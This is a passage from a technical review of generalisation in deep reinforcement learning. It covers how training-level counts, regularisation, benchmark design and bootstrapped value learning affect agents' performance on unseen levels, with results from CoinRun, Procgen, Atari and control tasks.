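| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Endless | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

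When trained on 100 levels, both the small and the deeper network failed on about a third of new levels. The deeper network's generalisation gap fell below two percentage points at 4,000 training levels, but the small network's did so only at 16,000. The small network's gap narrowed partly because its success on the training levels dropped by ten points as the training set grew.

The small network needed between 4,000 and 8,000 training levels to match the test score that the deeper network reached with 500. A still larger version of the deeper network did even better, although Cobbe and colleagues saw diminishing returns beyond that size. This agrees with Song and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that their largest network generalised best on CoinRun.

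The number of levels required also depends on the game. In a second environment, the agent searched for the exit of a maze between 3 and 25 cells wide. It saw only the 9 by 9 patch around it, so it had to remember where it had been. After training on 16,000 mazes, agents solved 99 per cent of the training mazes and 87 per cent of new ones. The gap fell below two percentage points only at 64,000 mazes, 16 times as many levels as the deeper network needed in CoinRun.

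In a harder version of CoinRun, with several coins scattered over platforms, the average training score fell from 14.0 to 10.4 as the training set grew from 100 levels to 1,600. This drop is expected, since memorising gets harder. The training score then rose, which would be unusual in supervised learning, and reached 15.2 at about 410,000 levels, where the test score was also 15.2. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum, in which an agent learns general skills on the many easy levels in a large set and can then use them on the hard ones.

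### Remedies from supervised learning

A game with a generator can easily produce extra levels, but in many real tasks additional training environments are hard to obtain or unavailable. Cobbe and colleagues therefore also tried other ways to narrow the gap, keeping the training set fixed at 500 CoinRun levels. The deeper network's gap at that size was 19 points.

Weight decay adds a penalty to the training loss proportional to the sum of the squared parameters, which discourages extreme values. It narrowed the gap noticeably and worked best with a coefficient of $10^{-4}$. Dropout worked best when it switched off 10 per cent of the network's units, but it helped less than weight decay, even with twice as many training steps. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using averages over each batch of data, also raised test success. So did data augmentation, which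 covered random rectangles of the screen with random colours. Combining weight decay, batch normalisation and augmentation was only slightly better than using the best of the three alone, which suggests that they correct much the same problem.

Making the agent's behaviour more random helped more than any of these. Cobbe and colleagues did this either by replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones or by increasing the bonus that PPO gives for unpredictable choices. The two methods helped about equally, but neither combined well with the other remedies.

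This need not conflict with the maze experiments, in which agents could still memorise random rewards despite sticky actions. CoinRun has a rule to learn, and noise can favour learning that rule over memorising routes without removing the ability to memorise. The kind of noise also differs, since a sticky action repeats the agent's last choice, while a random action often takes the agent somewhere it would not have gone.

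Kirk and colleagues list several later augmentation methods that raised both training and test scores on CoinRun or its successor, Procgen. Most alter only the image, because it is much easier to change a picture's colours than the laws of motion without changing which action is correct. Strong augmentation can also make training slower and less stable. The next section covers work that separates the policy network from the value network or distils one network into another.

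### Sixteen games

Results from one game might reflect its peculiarities, so *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes mazes, shooters, platform games and a harder version of CoinRun. Scores from the two versions of CoinRun are not comparable, because the earlier one displayed the character's speed in a corner of the screen and the new one does not.

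PPO agents trained for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels strongly overfitted the small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. Once the set was large enough, adding levels also raised the training score in many games, as it had in the harder CoinRun. Wider networks learned faster and generalised better. The widest had four times as many channels per layer as the narrowest of the same design, and so about 16 times as many parameters. The small Atari network almost completely failed to train.

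For routine use, Cobbe and colleagues recommend 500 training levels in the hard setting and 200 in the easy one. They chose 500 because generalisation begins to appear at about that number, which makes differences between methods visible. The standard protocol therefore deliberately gives agents too few levels to generalise well, and a large gap on Procgen partly results from that choice.

Another of their experiments imitated how researchers had trained agents on Atari. The agent always started on the same first level, moved to the next when it succeeded and went back to the beginning when it failed. In most games, agents became competent on the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. Testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

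A lack of variety can even prevent an agent from learning its training level. For eight of the games, Cobbe and colleagues picked one difficult level on which random play almost never finds a reward. PPO trained on that level alone still had an average return of zero after 200 million steps. A varied set includes levels that are easy enough for a beginner to solve by accident. (The section on sparse reward covers deliberate exploration.)

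### Changed rules and changed physics

In CoinRun and Procgen, the test levels come from the same generator as the training levels. A shifted distribution, as defined in the earlier table, is a harder test. Many old Atari games provide such shifts through alternative modes, originally made to entertain players, that change the speed, number or visibility of objects.

Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, used 13 such variants of four games. They trained DQN, a method that learns the value of each action by temporal-difference learning, for 50 million frames in a game's default mode and tested it in the others. In Freeway, where the player earns one point each time a chicken crosses a road, the agent scored 31.4 in the default mode. In a mode where some cars speed up and slow down, it scored 15.8, while an agent trained in that mode from the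 start scored 29.9. In a mode with more and faster vehicles, the default agent scored 0.2. During training, scores in two of the unfamiliar Freeway modes rose and then fell while the default score kept improving, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

An agent trained in the default mode of Hero, a maze game, could reach the third or fourth level. It scored 9,034 in that mode but only 82 in a mode that begins at the fifth level, where an agent trained from scratch scored 1,425. The fifth level adds few new elements, so Farebrother and colleagues suspect that the first agent had memorised its routes.

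Dropout combined with weight decay raised the two Freeway scores from 15.8 to 20.6 and from 0.2 to 5.8, but in Breakout the score in the altered mode fell from 43 to 31. Farebrother and colleagues had tuned the strength of both methods on Freeway, which may explain why the clearest gains came there. Regularisation helped more when the agent continued training in the new mode. After another 50 million frames in the harder Hero mode, a network first trained with regularisation averaged 4,105 points, compared with 497 for one first trained without it. Scores varied widely between runs, and in an even harder Hero mode both did worse than a network trained from scratch. The results from continued training also measure faster learning rather than zero-shot generalisation.

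*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) varied the physics of six control tasks to test interpolation and extrapolation separately. Each task had a default version with fixed parameters, a random version that drew them from a moderate range, and an extreme version that drew them from either side of that range. In the pendulum task, the default length was 1, the random version drew lengths between 0.75 and 1.25, and the extreme version drew them from 0.5 to 0.75 or from 1.25 to 1.5. The random version drew new values for every episode, so an agent trained on it for 15,000 episodes met 15,000 different contexts.

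Their interpolation score is the success rate of an agent both trained and tested on the random version. Their extrapolation score combines three success rates:

$$\text{Extrapolation} = \left(s_{D \to R} \times s_{D \to E} \times s_{R \to E}\right)^{1/3},$$

where $s_{D \to R}$, for instance, is the success rate after training on the default version and testing on the random one. These are the average percentages over the six tasks for networks without memory:

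| Training method | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage actor-critic (A2C) | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| PPO trained on its worst episodes (EPOpt) | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |

On average, ordinary training on varied physics was enough for good interpolation, but extrapolation was clearly worse. Results differed greatly between tasks. A2C balanced a pole on a cart in every interpolation test and scored 94 per cent on extrapolation. PPO made a one-legged robot hop the required distance 86 per cent of the time under default physics, but scored only 40 per cent on interpolation and 10 per cent on extrapolation.

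EPOpt, a method designed for robustness, updates the agent only on the tenth of episodes with the lowest reward. It improved PPO's averages, but the gains came from the three tasks with continuous actions, and it made PPO worse on the other three. When EPOpt was combined with A2C, the agent mostly failed to train. Packer and colleagues conclude that plain algorithms with varied training generalise better overall than the specialised methods they tried.

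The extrapolation score reflects both performance outside the training range and a lack of variety in training, because two of its three components come from agents trained on a single set of physical parameters. Comparing $s_{R \to E}$ alone with the interpolation score would isolate the effect of leaving the range.

### Which variation defeats the agent?

Packer and colleagues could separate interpolation from extrapolation because they controlled the physical parameters directly. Procgen does not allow this. Its seeds are arbitrary labels, so level 7 need not resemble levels 6 and 8. If an agent fails on new CoinRun levels, the cause might be wider pits, unfamiliar backgrounds or a new arrangement of enemies, and experimenters cannot tell which from the test score. Kirk and colleagues criticise purely procedural benchmarks for this reason. Experimenters can choose only how many seeds to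 train on, so the benchmark measures generalisation as a whole and gives little guidance on what to fix.

They recommend environments with controlled factors of variation, and use friction and gravity as an example. Suppose training varies friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1 in some episodes, and varies gravity between 0.5 and 1 with friction fixed at 1 in others. A test with friction 0.5 and gravity 1 is interpolation. A test with both at 0.5 combines familiar values in an unfamiliar way, and one with friction 1.1 and gravity 1.5 lies outside both ranges. An agent could pass the first test and fail the others, and the experimenter would know which kind of change caused each failure.

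Control over the factors helps only if the experiment varies them separately. In the extreme version of the tasks by Packer and colleagues, every parameter is outside its usual range at once, so the results do not show whether mass, length or force was the problem. *VIGOR* (2026) uses a more informative design. It tests agents that control simulated bodies from camera images and gives results for each of seven types of visual distraction at two levels of difficulty. Its method was the best, or close to the best, on every type except moving video backgrounds, a weakness that an average over all seven would have hidden.

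Procedural generation remains useful because designing thousands of layouts by hand is impractical. Kirk and colleagues surveyed 55 environments, 21 of which used it. They favour a mixture in which the experimenter sets the important factors and a generator fills in the rest. Obstacle Tower, a three-dimensional climbing game, works this way, with generated floor plans and adjustable visual themes. *Data Deletion Can Help in Adaptive RL* (2026) uses CARL, a collection of environments with explicit controls, because the only control Procgen offers is a seed.

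### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

Procgen is still in use, and its generalisation gap persists. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports significant differences between PPO's training and test performance in every game under the 200-level protocol. *Impoola* (2025) changes how the network summarises its image features and covers both difficulty settings. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) applies the 200-level protocol to a value-based method.

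Scores from different papers are hard to compare. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) examined the code behind 12 earlier Procgen projects. Of the 11 that tested on held-out levels, six reported a running average over many versions of the agent during training instead of testing a finished one. All 11 sampled their policy-gradient agents' actions from the policy's probabilities instead of always taking the most probable action, and nine of these did so without an explicit choice in the evaluation code.

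Keshari then trained PPO agents on 200 levels of eight games and compared both ways of choosing actions with completely random play. Training lasted 8 million steps, about a third of the usual number, so the scores on 100 held-out levels are well below the best achievable. The last column gives Cobbe and colleagues' approximate maximum score for the easy setting.

| Game | Random play | Agent, sampled actions | Agent, most probable action | Approximate maximum |
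|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | 64 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 32.4 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 40 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 10 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 13 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 19 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 13 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 10 |

In Miner, the same trained network scores five times as much as random play when it chooses its actions with some randomness, but only half as much as random play when it always takes its top-ranked action. One plausible reason is that an agent that always takes its top-ranked action can repeat a mistake forever, while a random choice eventually breaks the loop. In Heist, where the agent collects keys to open locks, its score on new levels was no better than chance. Longer training, to 25 million steps, raised its score on the 200 training levels to 6.94, against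 3.54 for random play there, but did not measurably improve its score on new levels.

*DiscoGen* (2026) briefly describes newer benchmarks that extend procedural generation to physics simulations and three-dimensional worlds. In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) trained PPO agents on increasingly large sets of generated *Super Mario Bros.* levels and tested them on 1,000 others. Training on more levels generally improved performance on the unseen ones, as it had in CoinRun eight years earlier.

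The largest recent gains on changed layouts have come from pretrained models. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6-Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts images and text, to control simulated robot arms directly from camera views. The model practised each task for at most 15 training episodes. Its parameters never changed. Instead, it rewrote a short text file of lessons after each episode, and the file stayed fixed during testing.

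On EBench, which has 510 test scenes with altered objects, backgrounds, instructions or layouts, the lessons raised the success rate from 46.7 to 81.7 per cent. The best model trained specifically for robots reached 61.4 per cent. On tasks that need high precision, the lessons raised success from 11.3 to 82.5 per cent. On RoboDojo, a second benchmark with 50 test layouts for each of 42 tasks, GPT-6-Astra succeeded 69.6 per cent of the time, the highest rate on the public leaderboard. RoboDojo is the better test of new layouts because some of the EBench test layouts had also appeared in training. Neither result shows that 15 episodes would be enough for an untrained network, because GPT-6-Astra had already learned from a very wide variety of images and text.

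*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* addresses changes in physics when developers can obtain an agent's score in extra environments but cannot record what happens there. PPO trains the agent in a few accessible environments, using a reward function that an evolutionary search adjusts to raise the agent's score in the extra ones. On simulated robots, this did about as well as training directly on all the environments together. The method still relies on the extra environments for variety.

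### Counting contexts

Every agent in the CoinRun table trained for the same 256 million steps. That was 2.56 million steps per level with 100 levels, and 16,000 steps per level with 16,000 levels. Agents with an unlimited supply of levels saw about 2 million of them, for about 128 steps each. The deeper network's test success rose from 67 to 98 per cent as the steps per level fell by a factor of 20,000.

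Ordinary sampling theory gives a reason to expect something like this. Suppose that an agent's score in an episode is its true average, plus an amount that depends on the level, plus random noise. If $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance between levels and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance between episodes on the same level, the average over $n$ levels with $m$ episodes on each has variance

$$\frac{\sigma_u^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nm}.$$

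More episodes per level shrink only the second term. If both variances equal 1, a million episodes on 100 levels leave a standard error of about 0.1, while 10,000 episodes on 10,000 different levels leave about 0.014. The formula applies to measuring a finished agent. Learning is more complicated, but further training steps on a familiar level also add little information about what other levels have in common. Readers can therefore infer little about expected generalisation from a report of a billion frames of experience unless it also gives the number of independent contexts.

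Contexts also differ in how much an agent can learn from them. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) compares ways of choosing training levels for Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, and tests the agents on 20 hand-designed levels. Agents trained on randomly generated levels failed every attempt at 12 of these. Agents trained with ACCEL, a method that keeps levels that are useful for learning and makes small changes to them, solved 11 of those 12 at least some of the time. Random generation can produce a great many levels that are impossible, trivial or too hard for a beginner, and an agent learns little from these even though they raise the number of training levels.

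For a peptide generator, the nearest equivalent of a new level is a new sequence. A generator probably learns much less about the rest of the sequence space from a thousand variants of one peptide, each with a single amino acid changed, than from a thousand unrelated peptides.

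## Why does learning from bootstrapped values generalise weakly?

Agents trained on the same levels can generalise differently, because the learning rule affects how much an update on one state changes the network's outputs for others. Several researchers have argued that bootstrapping, which uses a network's own estimates in its training targets, pushes the network towards storing a separate value for each state, as a table would. Testing this idea requires measuring how much an update on one state changes the outputs for other states.

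### Interference as an inner product

Take two cases, A and B, with losses $J(A)$ and $J(B)$. A gradient step on B with step size $\alpha$ changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla J(B)$. To first order, the loss on A then changes by

$$J_{\theta'}(A) - J_\theta(A) \approx -\alpha\,\nabla J(A)^{\top}\nabla J(B) = -\alpha\,\rho_{AB}.$$

The inner product $\rho_{AB}$ is the usual measure of interference. A step on B lowers the loss on A when $\rho_{AB}$ is positive, raises it when $\rho_{AB}$ is negative and leaves it almost unchanged when $\rho_{AB}$ is zero.

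If the loss is half the squared difference between the network's output $f$ and a target $y$, the inner product splits into factors. Writing $\delta = f - y$ for the error,

$$\rho_{AB} = \delta_A\,\delta_B\,\nabla f(A)^{\top}\nabla f(B).$$

A gradient step on input B changes the network's output at input A by about $-\alpha\,\delta_B \nabla f(A)^{\top}\nabla f(B)$. The factor $\nabla f(A)^{\top}\nabla f(B)$, called function interference, depends on the network and the inputs but not on the targets.

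There is no generalisation without function interference. Suppose an unseen case A has zero function interference with every training case throughout training. Then no training step changes the output at A, apart from terms of order $\alpha^2$, so the output at A stays at its arbitrary initial value. In a table, the output at A does not change at all, because entries share no parameters.

When function interference between two states A and B is high, training on B changes the network's output at A, but does not necessarily make it more accurate. Suppose the network estimates a value of 2 for both states, while the true values are 1 at A and 4 at B. Training on B raises both estimates, which moves the estimate at A further from its true value.

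Bootstrapping can make such a mistake grow. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* describes how this happens in deep Q-learning, which estimates the return $Q(s,a)$ for each action and uses the highest estimate in the next state to compute its target. Suppose, for illustration, that action $a$ in state $s$ earns a reward of 1 and that no reward follows. The true values are 1 for $Q(s,a)$ and 0 for every action in the next state $s'$. Let each update move $Q(s,a)$ halfway to its target and move $Q(s',a)$ by 80 per cent as much, because the two states look alike. With $\gamma = 1$, the first update gives estimates of 0.5 and 0.4. The next target is $1 + 0.4 = 1.4$, which is above the true value. Unless the agent also trains on $s'$, the estimates eventually settle at 5 and 4. A network trained on measured returns would settle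 at 1 and 0.8. It would still be wrong about $s'$, but the error would not feed back into its targets.

### Classifying images and exploring them

RL and supervised learning are hard to compare because they usually involve different data. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) avoids this problem with a game much like the hidden-image task described earlier. The images show house numbers or CIFAR-10 objects. At each step the agent either shifts an 8 by 8 window by 8 pixels, which uncovers more of the image, or names one of ten classes. The episode ends when the agent names the correct class or after 20 steps.

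Bengio and colleagues trained agents and classifiers with the same architecture on the same images. Some agents learned values with double DQN, a variant of DQN, while others used REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, which estimates no values. The researchers varied the size of the network and the number of training images, from 20 to 50,000. They added two regression tasks, in which a network predicts numbers from a fixed dataset, because learning values is closer to regression than to classification. They correlated function interference with the generalisation gap. A positive correlation means that networks with more interference tended to have larger gaps.

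| Training method | All training-set sizes together | Training sets of one size |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Above 0.9 | Positive |
| Value learning | Weakly negative | Strongly negative, given enough data |
| Regression | Weakly negative | Positive at some sizes, absent at others |
| Policy gradient | Positive, but weaker than for classification | Mostly weak, with one value of −0.60 |

In value learning, then, the networks with low interference tended to be the ones that had memorised. Function interference grows with the size of the gradients as well as with their alignment, and classifiers tend to develop larger weights and gradients as they overfit. This may explain the positive correlation in classification, even though generalisation requires some interference. Low interference therefore does not always mean that a network works like a lookup table.

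The correlation of 0.9 is weaker evidence than it seems. Except in the policy-gradient runs, the size of the training set almost entirely determined the generalisation gap, so the correlation may mostly reflect how interference changes with the amount of data. Comparing runs with the same training set size avoids this problem, and value learning and classification still differ in sign. But when all sizes are pooled, value learning resembles regression, so some of its difference from classification may come from predicting numbers rather than from bootstrapping.

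### Neighbouring states in Atari games

The Atari experiments in the same paper better isolate the effect of bootstrapping. Bengio and colleagues recorded games played by an expert agent, trained new networks on the recordings and measured how an update on one state changed the TD loss on states up to 30 steps before or after it. They averaged the results over three games, with ten runs of each.

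Some networks learned from fixed targets, which were either the measured returns, the expert's value estimates, or one-step targets of the form $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ with the expert's estimates in place of $Q$. In all three cases, an update also lowered the loss on neighbouring states, especially those within ten steps. When a network computed the one-step targets from its own estimates, as in ordinary Q-learning, these gains were more than ten times smaller and faded faster with distance. With two of the optimisers, plain gradient descent and RMSProp, the effect on neighbours was slightly harmful.

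The third fixed target has the same form as the Q-learning target, so looking only one step ahead cannot explain the difference in generalisation. The two targets differ only in that the estimates inside the Q-learning target come from a partly trained network and keep changing.

Agents that learned by playing from scratch had somewhat larger gains than networks that applied Q-learning to the expert's games. The gains were similar in the first 500,000 steps, so longer training does not explain the difference. Bengio and colleagues suggest that early random play shows the network only a narrow range of states, which may act as a curriculum.

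A method called TD(λ) makes it possible to vary the amount of bootstrapping. Let $G^n$ be a target that uses $n$ actual rewards and then the network's estimate for the state reached. TD(λ) averages these targets:

$$G^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\lambda^{n-1}G^{n}.$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary TD learning, and as $\lambda$ approaches 1 the target approaches the measured return. In the game Ms. Pac-Man, raising $\lambda$ made the gradients at neighbouring states more similar. It also increased the gains on neighbouring states, which exceeded those of Q-learning when $\lambda$ was high enough. (Detailed balance and trajectory balance offer a similar choice for GFlowNets, which a later section takes up.)

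### Errors of equal size and opposite sign

Bengio and colleagues use two sequences of value estimates to show how unstable targets can harm generalisation. The estimates are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 along one path through a game and 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 along another. Suppose there are no rewards and $\gamma = 1$, so the target for each state is the estimate for the next state. Suppose also that all the states have a function interference close to 1.

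In the first sequence, every estimate that has a successor is 1 below its target. In the second, the estimates are alternately 1 too low and 1 too high. The errors are the same size, so both sequences have the same average loss. If an update raises the first estimate and every other estimate rises with it, all the estimates in the first sequence move towards their previous targets. In the second sequence, the estimates of 1 move towards their previous targets, but the estimates of 2 move further away.

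The comparison assumes that the targets stay fixed. If they rose together with the estimates, no error would shrink in either sequence. DQN prevents this in the short term by computing its targets with a frozen copy of the network, refreshed every 10,000 updates in these experiments.

Bengio and colleagues tested whether sign changes matter in practice by measuring how much the sign of the TD error varied over five consecutive states of Ms. Pac-Man. Networks that combined high function interference with frequent sign changes earned much less reward. The two properties were also correlated (0.71). A much smaller learning rate reduced the damage but required many more updates.

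### Rough patterns first, smooth patterns last

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, asked which parts of a value function TD learning gets right first. Their analysis starts with a table of values, a fixed policy and very small update steps. Let $P$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. If $e_t$ is the list of errors at time $t$, learning from measured returns (Monte Carlo learning) gives $\frac{de_t}{dt} = -e_t$, so every error shrinks as $\exp(-t)$. TD learning gives

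$$\frac{de_t}{dt} = -(I - \gamma P)\,e_t,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Errors in neighbouring states now affect one another.

The eigenvectors of $P$ separate these effects. An eigenvector is a pattern of values over the states that keeps its shape when one replaces each value with the average over the states that follow. The only change is multiplication by a number, the eigenvalue $\lambda$ (unrelated to the λ in TD(λ)). A pattern with the same value everywhere has $\lambda = 1$. A pattern that changes sign at every step has $\lambda = -1$. Substituting $Pe = \lambda e$ into the equation shows that the error along an eigenvector shrinks as

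$$\exp\big(-t(1-\gamma\lambda)\big).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the rate is 0.01 for the smoothest pattern and 1.99 for the roughest, so TD learning corrects the roughest pattern 199 times as fast as the smoothest.

Suppose an agent alternates between two states, X and Y, and earns 1 each time it leaves X. The true values are about 50.25 and 49.75. These are the estimates at $t = 5$ if both start at zero:

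| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| TD learning | 2.69 | 2.19 |
| Monte Carlo learning | 49.91 | 49.41 |

TD learning already has the difference between the states almost exactly right, but both values are more than 47 too low. An agent can still act well on such estimates, since choosing an action requires only comparisons. Generalisation suffers more, because the common level of the values is the easiest part to carry over to an unseen state, and TD learning learns it last. Errors in the common level also add little to the TD loss, so training does little to correct them sooner. In this example, an equally large error in the difference pattern adds about 40,000 times as much to the loss.

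The experiments with partly random labels showed that supervised networks learn in the opposite order, picking up simple shared patterns before the exceptions. Lyle and colleagues argue that TD learning makes a network fit rough targets while its internal features are still forming, and that the features then keep states separate. In support, they trained networks first on rapidly varying targets and then on the value function of a simple driving task, and these networks interpolated badly between the training states. The formula applies only to tabular learning with a fixed policy and real eigenvalues, and an eigenvalue of −1 occurs only when the agent strictly alternates between two groups of states. Most environments have a narrower range of rates.

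### Update rank

To find out whether real agents behave this way, Lyle and colleagues introduced update rank. They take a sample of $n$ states, perform a training step on state $i$ and record the change in the estimate at every state $j$:

$$A_{ij} = V_{\theta_i}(x_j) - V_\theta(x_j).$$

They then restore the parameters and repeat this for the next state. In a table, each step changes one entry, so $A$ has non-zero numbers only on its diagonal and its rank is $n$. In a model with a single parameter, every step changes the estimates in the same proportions to one another, so $A$ has rank 1. For a network, they count only the singular values of $A$ that exceed a tenth of the largest, to leave out negligible effects.

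DQN agents on Atari games with frequent rewards started with a low update rank, but after training their update matrices resembled those of a tabular learner. When there was no reward, the rank stayed low throughout training. The theory predicts this because the targets have no rough components without reward. The contrast shows that reward drives the change, but not that the agents without reward generalised well, because they had nothing to learn.

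On Procgen, with only 10 training levels, Lyle and colleagues compared value networks, which estimate values, with policy networks, which choose actions. When the two were separate, the value network had the highest update rank early in training in every game, and the policy networks had the lowest. Later in training, some policy networks had a higher update rank than the value network, so policy gradients do not always keep the update rank low.

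### Training a fresh network on the finished one

If inaccurate early targets weaken generalisation, a new network that never trains on them should generalise better. In distillation, a newly initialised student network learns to reproduce the outputs of the trained agent, called the teacher, on states that the teacher visited.

Lyle and colleagues distilled the policies of PPO agents that had trained on 10 Procgen levels. Performance on new levels improved significantly in five games:

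- BigFish, in which the player eats smaller fish
- CaveFlyer, in which a spaceship finds its way through caves
- Chaser, a maze game similar to Pac-Man
- Climber, a platform game
- BossFight, a shooter

In the other games, the student's generalisation gap was no worse than the teacher's, but its scores did not clearly improve. On Atari, students were also less likely than their teachers to change their action when noise was added to the image.

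Lyle and colleagues attribute the improvement to the absence of TD gradients and to targets that no longer change. The experiment can't separate these two effects from each other or from any benefit of starting again with fresh parameters. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) point out that a theory about the smoothness of values only indirectly explains gains from distilling a policy.

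A different theory is based on symmetry. Under strict assumptions, including extremely wide networks, it bounds how far the averaged output of a group of distilled students can fall short of the best policy in new environments. One part of the bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of students, and the other shrinks as the training environments cover more of the possible variation.

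A simulated arm that reaches for a target illustrates both parts. The arm's shoulder can lie in any direction from the target, and training uses a few evenly spaced directions. With four training directions, one student scored 0.78 in new directions, the average of 10 students scored 0.86 and the average of 100 scored 0.98. All scored about 1.17 in training. A single student trained on eight directions scored 1.11 in new directions, so doubling the number of training directions helped more than averaging 100 students.

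Weltevrede and colleagues also tested a four-room grid world that breaks most of the theory's assumptions. Ten students, distilled on an unusually wide range of states from the training levels, did significantly better on new levels than their teacher. Gathering those states took about 12 per cent more environment steps than the teacher's training.

### Values that depend on the level

Values can also harm generalisation for a reason unrelated to bootstrapping. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) describes two levels of the Procgen game Ninja that begin with equivalent scenes but different backgrounds. The correct first action in both is to move right. A trained agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, and the only reward is 10 points at the end, so the starting values differ. With $\gamma = 0.99$, for example,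 they are about 7.9 and 6.1.

To predict these values accurately, a network has to recognise the level, perhaps by the colour of its background. It would have to do this even if it were trained on perfectly measured returns. Standard PPO uses one network for both values and actions, so background features learned for the values can also influence the actions.

Splitting the network into separate policy and value networks doesn't work on its own, because the policy gradient is too sparse and noisy to train good visual features. In their method DAAC, Raileanu and Fergus therefore also train the policy network to predict each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour. The advantage depends less on how many steps remain than the value does. A second version, IDAAC, also penalises features that would let another network tell which of two moments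 in an episode came first.

The table compares both with phasic policy gradient (PPG), which also uses separate networks but periodically trains the policy network to predict values. The scores are averages over the 16 Procgen games after training on 200 levels, scaled so that PPO is 100 in each column.

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
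| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG did best in training but worst of the three on new levels. On four games, Raileanu and Fergus also tried a separate policy network that predicts values instead of advantages, and a single network that predicts both. Both did worse than DAAC on new levels, which supports the claim that value prediction harms the policy's features. They also argue that PPO agents with less accurate value predictions generalised better. This is less convincing, because those agents had also trained on more levels, which makes values harder to fit and improves generalisation anyway.

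*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* measured what the two networks learn. Compared with PPO's shared features, a separate policy network's features contained 20 per cent less information about which training level the agent was on, while the value network's contained 35 per cent more. The paper proves that the generalisation gap is at most

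$$\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,I(Z_A;L)},$$

where $|L|$ is the number of training levels, $D$ bounds the range of values and $I(Z_A;L)$ is the information about the level in the policy's features. Because of the square root, 20 per cent less information lowers this limit by only 11 per cent. The paper also notes a conflict in earlier results: some groups found that training the policy network to predict values improves generalisation, and others found the reverse.

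### Steadier targets and fresher networks

Another approach keeps bootstrapping but changes how the network fits its targets. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) divides the range of possible values into bins and trains the network as a classifier to predict a probability for each bin. The estimated value is the average of the bin positions, weighted by the predicted probabilities. The best version spreads each target over about six neighbouring bins.

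Learning values by classification instead of regression raised scores by about 30 per cent on single Atari games with one type of large network, and by 67 per cent on simulated robot tasks. It also improved performance as networks grew, whereas performance with regression got worse. Part of the advantage came from handling noise better. When Farebrother and colleagues switched off sticky actions, which made the Atari games deterministic, classification and regression performed about equally well. Most of these experiments tested agents on the games or tasks they had trained for, so they are stronger evidence of better learning than of better generalisation to new levels.

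Changing targets may also reduce a network's ability to learn anything new, a problem known as loss of plasticity. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) links this problem to memorisation, which it traces to unstructured early targets. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 50 remedies and finds that general regularisation often works better than methods designed for RL.

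This kind of damage can also occur without bootstrapping. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recall that supervised networks that continue from earlier training generalise worse than fresh ones given the same data, even though the labels never change. They then trained PPO in rounds on a small grid game, in one experiment adding 100 levels from the same distribution each round. A network that kept its parameters between rounds did worse on unseen levels than one that started afresh each round. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, restored training performance but did not reliably help on unseen levels. Methods that continually pull the parameters back towards their starting values, or shrink them and add noise, improved performance on both training and unseen levels.

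The two problems can also differ in importance. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to three simulated control tasks. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, and helped more as the agent's observations became noisier. In the most difficult settings, however, unstable TD learning was the main cause of failure, and gradual loss of plasticity mattered less.

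### When low interference and bootstrapping help

Low interference makes TD learning more stable. Lyle and colleagues demonstrate this on a ring of 50 states, where the agent always moves to the next state and only state 25 gives a reward. Training updates only states 1 to 40, so the values of the last ten can change only through generalisation, yet the target for state 40 depends on the value of state 41.

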